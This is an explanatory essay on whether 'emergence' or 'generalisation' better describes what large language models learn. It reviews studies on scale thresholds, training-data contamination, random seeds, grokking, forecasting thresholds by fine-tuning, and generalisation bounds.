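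Some researchers call whatever a model learned from its pre-training data "emergent". Used this way, the word adds nothing to "learned", which is what Rogers and Luccioni would call such properties. They point out that learning from the data is the expected result of successful training. In lecture slides, Rogers (2025) asks whether people could "just say 'machine learning'" here, and suggests "training dynamics" for what others call emergence during training.

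Rogers and Luccioni doubt the definition by scale for two reasons. First, smaller models have sometimes matched the supposedly emergent behaviour of larger ones. The smaller models had extra help, such as reformatted questions, but Rogers and Luccioni answer that large models also get help when researchers use additional examples to choose a good prompt. Second, the training data may be contaminated, meaning that it contains test questions or close copies of them. If two models have both seen such material, the larger one should do better because it has more capacity to learn it, and emergence by scale would then follow from ordinary learning.

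The two senses still differ. Suppose a small and a large model train on the same chess transcripts, and only the large one learns a certain opening. "Learned" describes what the large model did but leaves out that the small one failed. By Rogers and Luccioni's argument, a difference in capacity may fully explain this, so a finding of emergence by scale is not evidence that a model has gone beyond its training data.

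Rogers and Luccioni find Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics convincing as a reply to the claim that abilities appear sharply, and they add that there are too few models of intermediate size to show a sharp rise. Wei points out that OpenAI could forecast some of GPT-4's results from models trained with far less computation, while such forecasts failed on other tasks. Rogers and Luccioni reply that GPT-4's developers knew in advance which evaluations they wanted to predict and optimised for predictable scaling, while nobody had planned for the unpredictable BIG-bench tasks. The two cases therefore differ in how people prepared as well as in the tasks. Wei could still say that some tasks are hard to forecast, but the size of his contrast is not good evidence of how much tasks differ in predictability.

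### Abilities without training data

The remaining sense is an ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. Rogers and Luccioni think this could mean either that the model saw no training data for the ability or that it trained on such data without its developers knowing.

The latter definition is ironic. If it were right, they write, training language models would be "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Their example is ChatGPT's ability to produce plausible but often illegal chess moves, which is unsurprising because the Web contains so many records of chess games. GPT-3's ability to build websites surprised its developers, but websites are also common on the internet. A developer's surprise is evidence of what the developer knew, but it is weak evidence of where the ability came from.

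That leaves abilities for which the training data contained nothing relevant. To prove that an ability is emergent in this sense, researchers would have to show that the model's answers could not have been based on anything in that data. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models with secret training data. Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody can do it for open models either, because there is no established method for tracing an answer to all the text that might have contributed to it. They conclude that there is no evidence for such emergent properties, and call them a hypothesis, "if not wishful thinking".

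Writing new test questions doesn't solve the problem, because a new question may closely resemble an old one, and a search for exact copies won't find the resemblance. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training set, even though those training sets are far smaller than a language model's. Training data may also include questions that aren't on the public Web. Researchers submitted their hardest questions to GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, and until spring 2023 the company could by default use such submissions for training.

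Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2023 study that tested GPT-4 on newly written questions and checked them against public web data. It concluded that the model had a very advanced theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. At least two later studies concluded the opposite. The disagreement shows that success on new questions can be misleading, although it doesn't show that GPT-4 had seen similar ones in training.

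Rogers uses GPT-3's translation between English and French to ask how much relevant training data a model can have before an ability stops counting as emergent. She asks whether translation would count if the data contained no word lists, no translated word lists, no parallel texts, or no French. Without any French, a model could hardly learn to translate into it. If only parallel texts were missing, the model might still translate by combining what it learned from each language separately, which would be impressive but would depend on a lot of relevant data. The strictest reading of emergence therefore excludes almost any ability a model could have, and the loosest includes ordinary learning. Anyone who claims that a model has an untrained ability needs to specify exactly what was missing from the data.

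Researchers can do this when they build the training set themselves, as Othello-GPT's creators did. But millions of legal games contain plenty of evidence about the rules. The network does more than copy, since it uses an internal representation of the board, but it had relevant data to learn from.

Rogers and Luccioni also cite evidence that seems to favour training data as the explanation. Among 30 language models, the more accurate ones were more likely to reproduce copyrighted text. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on older benchmarks than on newly released ones. Neither finding is conclusive, because a larger model may both memorise more and reason better, and the new benchmarks may be harder.

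Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) offer a more direct challenge in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, attributing nearly all supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning. Their study covered 18 models, according to Rogers and Luccioni. On this account, instruction tuning helps a model use in-context learning and doesn't give it separate new abilities. This reduces a long list of abilities to one, but in-context learning was itself among the original examples of emergence. Rogers and Luccioni therefore cite another study, which found that in-context learning appeared only in transformers whose training sequences were structured like the test prompts. If that holds for large language models, the one remaining ability also depends on the data.

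Aoun goes further in a *Communications of the ACM* article, saying that a language model only appears to add, because it has seen similar sums in its training data. The article suggests testing this by asking the model to add a 15-digit number to a 14-digit one. Failure would show that the model had no reliable general method, but not that it had memorised shorter sums. Many people who can add two-digit numbers in their heads would fail too. Rogers and Luccioni make the more defensible claim that nobody has ruled out training data as the source of such apparent abilities.

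They also consider the philosophical sense of emergence, using the example of a tornado, which consists of dust and debris but behaves differently from either. They accept that this sense applies to language models, because researchers can't yet examine a model's weights and explain what it has learned. But it applies equally to most deep learning models, including a small network that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Their reason also depends on what researchers can currently explain, so better explanations could make the word obsolete, as in Lewes's account.

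### What the sceptics distrust

One objection to the word "emergence", shared by Yudkowsky and Kulbashian, is that it creates a feeling of mystery. Yudkowsky wrote that people enjoy having "a sacred mystery to worship", and Kulbashian thinks the word discourages them from investigating further. Several of Yudkowsky's readers said instead that, to them, the label marked a subject that deserved more research. Neither side offered evidence about what researchers do after they call something emergent.

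Rogers and Luccioni worry more about publicity. They write that researchers who repeat vague claims add to stories shaped by business interests and may mislead the public and themselves. Rogers's slides quote researchers who admit that language models are unsuitable for their task but still believe the models' "emergence capabilities" hold promise for it. The *Nature* referee who suspected hype in "emergent misalignment" had a similar concern.

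Rogers and Luccioni also warn that people who believe abilities simply emerge may decide that nobody can or needs to specify when a model is safe, and then deploy it without testing it on the people it will affect. Their argument is plausible, but it concerns the combined effect of beliefs about emergence and robustness, and they don't measure how much the word "emergence" contributes. Safety researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion, that unpredictable abilities are a reason for more testing.

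Claims about catastrophic risk are another source of distrust. The University of Cambridge's announcement of a talk by Rogers, *A sanity check on emergent properties*, notes that the "mainstream narrative" sometimes treats these properties as an existential risk to mankind, even though researchers disagree about how to define them. The post *Let's Talk About Emergence* gives an example of a risk argument that went beyond its sources. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in a paper on unsolved safety problems that machine-learning systems, like self-organising systems, often show spontaneously emergent capabilities. According to the post, neither of the two papers they cited had described its own findings that way.

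Scepticism about the word doesn't imply scepticism about the risk, however. Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning that AI could destroy humanity.

Other researchers consider emergence the deeper concept. Krakauer and colleagues call intelligence "a consummate emergent property", though they reject most claims of emergence in language models. Havlík uses the word to describe a basic problem of modern AI, "creation without understanding", in which engineers build systems whose behaviour they can't derive from the parts. *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025), a review of the concept, compares the arrival of ChatGPT to a phase transition, calls this "more than just a physics metaphor", and credits Wei and colleagues with making the idea rigorous. That credit is too generous, because Krakauer and colleagues' objection to comparing jumps in test scores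 with phase transitions applies to Wei and colleagues' plots.

### What the polls measured

No published survey appears to have measured whether AI researchers trust the word "generalisation" more than "emergence". The closest evidence comes from Rogers, who has polled researchers about emergent properties for several years. In her slides for *A Sanity Check on Emergent Properties* (2023), Rogers invited the audience at a Copenhagen conference to vote online before she gave her own view. In July 2024 she wrote on Bluesky that the most common meaning of "emergence" in her polls was properties that the training data does not support, and that this meaning also had the least evidence behind it.

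Rogers's 2025 slides report results from 220 researchers and PhD students in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Most took "emergence" to mean roughly the same as "generalisation", but most also did not believe in emergence. Few NLP researchers would deny that models generalise at all, so the respondents probably had a stronger kind of generalisation in mind. The announcement of Rogers's Cambridge talk describes emergence as "a kind of generalization beyond training data", and a researcher can accept that models succeed on unseen test questions while doubting that they go far beyond their training data.

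The poll therefore supports the claim that many researchers use the two words for overlapping ideas. It also shows that many doubt models have emergent properties, but this is different from thinking that "emergence" is a bad word. The respondents may also be unrepresentative, especially if Rogers recruited them at talks about her own doubts, as she did in Copenhagen.

A larger survey suggests that "generalisation" has a high reputation. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) is based on complete answers from 303 researchers in fields including NLP, machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience. They agreed most on three criteria of intelligence: generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. Only 29% considered current systems intelligent. Because many of these researchers regard generalisation as a mark of intelligence,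 saying that a model generalises is more than a technical remark to them. But the survey asked what counts as intelligence and did not compare the reputations of "generalisation" and "emergence".

Researchers' impressions of their colleagues' views are a poor substitute for a survey. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people in the field to give their own opinions and predict everyone else's. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems and how many considered benchmarks useful.

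## Whether abilities appear suddenly under better measurement

People who disagree about whether an ability appeared suddenly may be disagreeing about the test score, about whether anyone could have forecast the change, or about what happened inside the network. A change can be sudden in one of these senses but not in another. A pupil's grade can jump from a fail to a pass while her knowledge grows steadily, and a kettle switches itself off abruptly, though anyone with a thermometer in the water can predict when. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote mainly about scores, Wei's reply was mostly about forecasts, and Krakauer and colleagues care most about what happens inside the network.

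### Loss instead of size

PaLM's success against larger models suggests that size alone is a poor guide to ability, because it leaves out the training data. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted abilities against pre-training loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

In one study, researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets. On each dataset, the results for all three sizes fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, but on most datasets they did not when plotted against computation. A small model that has trained for a long time therefore performs like a large model that reached the same loss sooner.

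On eight of the datasets, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then started to rise. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.11. The four datasets were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, GSM8K's mathematical word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, which all stayed close to chance on these four datasets.

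Scores climb gradually once they rise above chance level, so the change at 2.2 is a bend in the curve rather than a leap. It could still look like a leap to a researcher who tested only one model on each side of the bend. The threshold shared by the four datasets is also less remarkable than it first seems, because the datasets are two pairs of very similar tests.

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is an all-or-nothing metric, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous ones. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed at chance level until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement wasn't progress on the task. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all four options. Suppose that each option is correct equally often, and compare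 two models that ignore the question completely:

always certain of option A: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × (1² + 1²) = 1.5

25% for every option: (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Suppose two models know nothing about the answers to a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. The first puts all its probability on one option at random, and its Brier score averages 1.5. The second gives each option a probability of 25% and scores 0.75, which is twice as good because lower scores are better. This improvement reflects no knowledge of the answers, so on this argument only a Brier score below 0.75 is evidence that a model has learned anything about the questions.

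Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in the performance of Google's LaMDA models. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks in that comparison, so most of the smooth improvement was among models that did not. Their calculation depends on a guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options.

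They make a related objection to an earlier study, in which models gave steadily higher probability to the correct answers of BIG-bench questions. The wrong answers also became more probable. For example, if the question is what the capital of Australia is, a larger model might raise the probability of "Canberra" from 0.001 to 0.01 and that of "Sydney" from 0.002 to 0.02, so that "Sydney" is still twice as probable. A continuous metric can therefore rise smoothly because the model is getting better at something else, such as narrowing the answer to Australian cities.

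These results are good evidence that continuous scoring doesn't always remove a threshold. But Du and colleagues didn't rescore GSM8K, whose solutions are many tokens long, so they didn't test the case where the exact-match argument is strongest.

On their new definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower pre-training loss have it. They write this as a formula for the score above chance, where L is the loss and η is the threshold:

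score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

The function f rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss depends on the number of parameters, N:

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants. Combining the two formulas gives the smallest model that has the ability:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With invented values of 1.7 for L∞, 100 million for N₀ and 0.25 for α, a model reaches a threshold loss of 2.2 at 1.6 billion parameters. Training on more text lowers the loss at every size, so a smaller model can cross the threshold. The definition therefore accounts for both the size thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported and later models crossing them at smaller sizes.

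The threshold of 2.2 applies only to these models. Loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens, so losses from different companies' models are not directly comparable. Du and colleagues confirmed with published results from Meta's LLaMA models and another series, Pythia, that loss predicts performance. They could not use either series to test whether the threshold exists elsewhere, because the largest Pythia model still scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released the copies of LLaMA saved during training.

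### Differences between training runs

All 28 smaller models stayed near chance on the four datasets, so the evidence for what happens beyond the threshold comes from just three training runs. Wei and colleagues also plotted only one run per model. This is a problem if the outcome depends on the seed, the number that determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data.

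Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers of several sizes, using 200 different seeds for each size. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and using hints that marked each digit's position. The researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers to measure length generalisation, which is success on problems longer than those in training.

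At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one, but the average rose more smoothly. The share of networks scoring above 20% also rose fairly steadily, except for a sharp increase between two and three layers.

A small example shows how an average can hide the clusters. Suppose that a researcher trains ten networks at each size, and that each one either learns the method and scores 90% or fails and scores 0%:

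| Network size | Networks that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 of 10 | 18% | 0% |
| Medium | 4 of 10 | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 6 of 10 | 54% | 90% |
| Very large | 8 of 10 | 72% | 90% |

The average rises by 18 percentage points at every step, although no network scores close to 18%, 36% or 54%. Ten medium networks that all scored 36% would produce the same average. A researcher who trained only one network of each size would see scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90% about 23% of the time, more often than any other sequence, and might conclude that the ability needs a large network. About 10% of the time, the scores would be 0%, 90%, 0% and 90%.

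Chance can therefore make performance appear to fall with scale. Zhao and colleagues also found a decline on a counting task that did not come from using too few seeds. The average score fell and then rose again as the networks got wider. The average among successful networks improved throughout, and the dip came entirely from a lower probability of success. Wei had pointed out that harsh scoring can't explain tasks on which larger models do worse before they do better. A change in the probability of success could explain some of them, although the evidence here comes from one task and very small networks.

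To check whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token in each answer, averaged over the test. The average loss over all tokens would have been a poor choice, because one wrong digit spoils a 40-digit sum but hardly changes the average. The clusters remained, so on this task individual networks really differed in whether they had learned a method that worked for longer numbers.

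There was also a real threshold, but at a smaller size than a single run per size would suggest. No one-layer network, however wide, learned to count beyond the lengths in its training data, although all of them were nearly perfect at those lengths. In the addition task, successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads (units that pass information between tokens) per layer when they varied width. Larger sizes were needed before most networks succeeded. The smallest network that can learn a method may therefore be much smaller than the one in which a researcher first sees it.

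Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues modified an existing smaller one, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored close to 0%. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The loss at 10% also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group. Loss on ordinary training text, by contrast, formed one smooth group.

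A score of 0% on a test with four options is worse than guessing. The low cluster consisted of models that failed to give their answer in the required form, so these experiments measure whether models have learned the format of a test more than whether they know the answers. Format is unlikely to fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test with prompts much like those of MMLU. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU has a threshold because its questions are harder.

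Seeds can also affect which rule a network learns. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions using examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second gives an ungrammatical sentence beginning with "Doesn't". Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on such sentences. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

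### A shift during the training of a small model

Wei and colleagues compared finished models, but a sudden change can also happen while a single model is training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a transformer with 3.6 million parameters that learned to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. During training, the researchers measured the length of the words it produced, how many were correct and incorrect, and how varied its vocabulary was. They also compared the variation in word counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. These measures shifted together early in training, when the model began to produce recognisable words instead of random fragments. The training and validation losses showed no such shift. The researchers plotted the results on a linear axis, so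 a logarithmic scale can't have produced the shift.

The choice of measure may still have produced the sudden change. A string counts as a correct word only if all its characters fit together. This is another kind of all-or-nothing scoring, so the number of correct words can rise steeply while the prediction of single characters improves smoothly. The different measures are also not independent evidence, because they all come from the same generated text. The experiment shows that a change obvious to a reader may not appear in a loss curve, but it is weak evidence that the network reorganised itself.

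### Forecasting the threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast thresholds using only models whose scores were still at or very near chance level. They had found that fine-tuning on a task allows weaker models to succeed at it, and that more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further towards weak models. They could therefore measure the threshold at several amounts of data and extrapolate to almost none:

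1. Take copies of a model with 3 billion parameters from different stages of its training.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data for the task, in some cases only a few hundred examples.
3. Fit a formula that relates the threshold loss, E, to the number of fine-tuning examples, D.
4. Use the formula to estimate the threshold when D is just the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

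The formula has three constants, k, α and C, which the researchers estimate from the results:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They tested the method on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, a set of common-sense questions, and a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. The true thresholds came from versions of the same model with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

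An error of that size can matter. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA 2 models to forecast when the series would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. Snell and colleagues put the threshold about 0.15 nats beyond that model, which they converted into roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. That small difference in nats was equivalent to a more than fourfold increase in size. Checking the forecast would require training a larger model on the same data.

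They also measured how early the method could forecast the threshold. It worked with 4.3 times less computation than the first model past the threshold had needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on grammar questions and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. Researchers could therefore forecast the threshold on these four benchmarks from about half the computation or less, which Wei had thought impossible for some behaviours. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 spanned a much larger gap in computation, but they were for scores that had already begun to rise.

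There are reasons to expect worse results on a new task. Snell and colleagues compared several versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks they used to report its accuracy. On GSM8K, one forecast failed although an earlier and a later one succeeded. They also warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent. Above all, developers can't use the method to anticipate abilities that nobody has considered, because it requires examples of the ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still describes forecasts of task performance as substantially noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss.

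Snell and colleagues found a second case of a threshold under continuous scoring. The probability their models assigned to the correct answer on MMLU and on the common-sense questions still stayed flat and then rose. This threshold was also predictable to a limited extent.

### Grokking on modular addition

In grokking, generalisation itself starts suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, whose subtitle describes it as "generalization beyond overfitting". In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated how grokking happens and introduced it as a case of emergent behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* discusses grokking under the heading "Emergent Generalization", which combines the two terms.

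Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 wraps around to 37 (150 − 113). They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low. It rose to almost 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Loss, the usual continuous alternative to accuracy, also fell suddenly on the unseen pairs, so measuring it instead doesn't remove the jump.

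The researchers then worked out how the finished network calculates its answers. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then compares the result with every possible answer, c. For numbers a and b, the comparison is:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

This has its highest value, 1, when c is the correct answer. The frequency k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. A single low frequency distinguishes poorly between neighbouring answers. With k = 1, an answer that is one too high still gets 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the results. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and an answer that is one too high gets about −2.

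Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse, while removing everything except the five improved it slightly. This is strong evidence that the network used the method the researchers had described.

Knowing the method allowed them to follow its development in earlier copies of the network. They measured how well each copy performed using only the five frequencies, and how well it could still answer the training questions without them. Training divided into three phases:

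| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training answers without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The network gradually came to rely on the five frequencies, while its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The network lost its memorised answers, and its loss on unseen pairs fell suddenly |

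The general method was therefore present well before the score improved. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a later study of similar networks, the memorised answers acted as noise that hid the general method's effect. Weight decay, a training rule that constantly pushes the weights towards zero, removed those answers. The general method gives correct answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never learned to answer the unseen pairs.

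Some changes inside the network were abrupt, however. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the network slowly built its new method, then dropped sharply during the much faster cleanup, when the network got rid of the old one. The representation of the numbers also became concentrated on a few frequencies quite quickly at that point.

These measurements also didn't forecast the change. Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies of the finished network, which nobody knew at epoch 1,400. They say they have no general way to predict when the change will happen. If they had known the network's method in advance, they could at least have seen that something was developing. Researchers studying a large language model would first have to find out which method to look for.

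The delay between memorisation and generalisation also depends on the amount of training data. With enough data, the networks improved on old and new pairs at the same time, although both losses still fell sharply. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker than in arithmetic and needed a slightly unusual training set-up. Language models read most of their training text only once, whereas the arithmetic network saw the same pairs thousands of times. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model might still fit one pattern in its data, such as addition, long before it fits the rest, which could produce a similar change in that ability. They don't test this idea.

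### Rapid gains in 2026

Commercial models can also improve very quickly on a single test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, according to the revised version of ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

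The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rose much more evenly. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best score was growing by about 15 points a year. Its later analysis, with data to September 2026, put the growth at 14 points a year. The index and ARC-AGI-3 use different scales, so 14 points on one can't be compared directly with 62 percentage points on the other, but the shapes of the trends differ. An index can rise steadily even if every benchmark in it jumps, provided the jumps come at different times, much as the average over seeds rose steadily in the example above.

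Neither trend shows whether an ability emerges with scale. Successive products differ in their training data, design and developers as well as in size. They also differ in post-training, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into a product. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that post-training can shift performance considerably without any change in pre-training computation. Developers may also work on a weakness once a new benchmark has revealed it. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. On the same day, and with no change in size, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts.

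A controlled test would use models of several sizes with the same design, training data and harness, and train each size from many random seeds. Researchers have done this with small networks, but for a commercial-scale model even a second training run is very expensive.

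## Whether generalisation is the better-established term

"Generalisation" looks like the more solid term partly because generalisation is easier to test for than emergence by scale. Researchers have a standard way to measure it, and learning theory, the branch of statistics that deals with learning from examples, has theorems about it. The term deserves this reputation in its narrow, statistical sense, but much less in the looser sense people use when they say that a language model generalises.

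### What a held-out test can prove

Anyone with a labelled dataset can run a held-out test, which uses cases set aside at random before training. Two teams that do this with the same data and kind of model should get similar results. Emergence by scale has no test this simple. Wei and his colleagues had to judge by eye whether a curve had risen above chance.

Statisticians can also calculate how misleading a measured error might be. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a bound, a limit that holds with a chosen probability. For a model that is simply right or wrong on each case, it is:

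true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

The true error is the model's error rate over every case the source might produce, and n is the number of training cases. The bound fails with probability at most δ. P is the weight the researcher gives each possible model before looking at the data, and these weights sum to at most 1.

Suppose a developer lists 1,000 possible spam filters, gives each a weight of 1/1,000, and then picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on 1,000 training e-mails. It misclassifies 2% of them. With δ at 5%, the bound is:

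2% + √((ln 1,000 + ln 20) ÷ 2,000) = 2% + √((6.9 + 3.0) ÷ 2,000) ≈ 2% + 7% = 9%

The developer can be 95% confident that the filter will misclassify at most 9% of all e-mails from that source. Starting with a million candidates would raise the limit only to about 11%. The same formula covers a held-out test. The developer finished the filter before anyone looked at the test e-mails, so there is only one candidate and P is 1. If the filter gets 5% of 1,000 test e-mails wrong, its true error is, with the same confidence, at most about 9%.

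The guarantee assumes nothing about what spam looks like or how the filter works, but it does assume that every case, old and new, is an independent draw from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If spammers change their methods next month, the 9% figure will no longer apply.

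Older bounds use the capacity of a whole class of models instead of weights. Capacity measures how flexibly the class can fit any labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point on a chart, and the shopper draws a straight line to separate the good ones from the bad. If there are three mangoes and they aren't in a row, some line will separate them whichever ones are good, but with four this can fail, for instance if the good ones are at opposite corners of a square. Straight lines therefore have a low capacity, and curves have a higher one. A central theorem of the field is that, given enough data from any source, a small training error guarantees a small true error if and only if the class has finite capacity, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower.

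### Networks that memorised random labels

These capacity bounds turned out to be useless for large neural networks. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed why with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with a random one, so a photograph of a cat might be labelled "truck". They trained standard networks on these images without changing any settings.

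| Network | Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three layers of 512 neurons | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network with three layers of 512 neurons | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

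Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. But the networks memorised the training labels almost perfectly, and this lengthened training by only a small constant factor. They could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, another version of Inception memorised 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

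The generalisation gap of the small Inception network was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Its size, design and training method were the same both times, so none of these alone can explain the difference. A bound that depends only on the network's capacity must cover both cases, so it can't be lower than 90 points and is worthless as a guarantee for the network trained on true labels.

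Counting possible networks gives an even weaker bound. Inception had 1,649,402 parameters. If each takes up 32 bits and every setting gets equal weight, ln(1/P) is about 36.6 million. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the formula limits the true error to about 1,900%.

Another common explanation was regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Two examples are weight decay and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, such as random crops. Inception's test accuracy on true labels was 89.05% with both techniques and 85.75% with neither, so they helped, but most of the accuracy did not depend on them.

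Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of random labels from none to all. The networks always fitted the training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew. A single network could therefore learn the real pattern from the correctly labelled images and memorise the rest. They proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labels on n cases, where d is the number of values that describe each case. For CIFAR-10 that is 2 × 50,000 + 3,072, or about 103,000 parameters, and Inception had 16 times as many.

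The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that training can succeed completely when generalisation is no better than guessing, so a proof that training will converge may reveal nothing about generalisation. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) complicates the contrast between memorising and learning. Researchers trained networks on randomly labelled images and then continued training them on new images. The earlier training sometimes helped, even when the new images had their real labels, apparently because the networks had learned something about the images themselves while memorising the random labels. Under other conditions the earlier training hindered the networks, because their later layers had become too specialised.

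### Whether older theory covers these results

Wilson argues that deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He doesn't dispute the experiment, but says that much simpler models behave the same way and that theorems from before the deep-learning boom already account for that behaviour.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, with powers up to 150. Such a polynomial can pass through almost any set of points, so a statistician would normally expect it to do badly on new ones. Wilson adds a penalty that gets stronger for higher powers. If the points lie on a straight line, the polynomial stays close to a straight line, because that fits them with the smallest penalty. If the points are pure noise, it uses the higher powers and fits the noise. He also reports that Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, reproduce the results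 for partly random labels on CIFAR-10. He concludes that a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise, as long as it is biased towards simple fits when they are available.

The bound expresses this preference through the weight P. Instead of weighting all networks equally, a researcher can give more weight to those that compress into a small file:

P ≈ 2^(−size of the compressed file in bits)

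Suppose that a network classifies all 50,000 training images correctly and compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. Then ln(1/P) is about 5,545, and the bound is:

0% + √((5,545 + 3) ÷ 100,000) ≈ 24%

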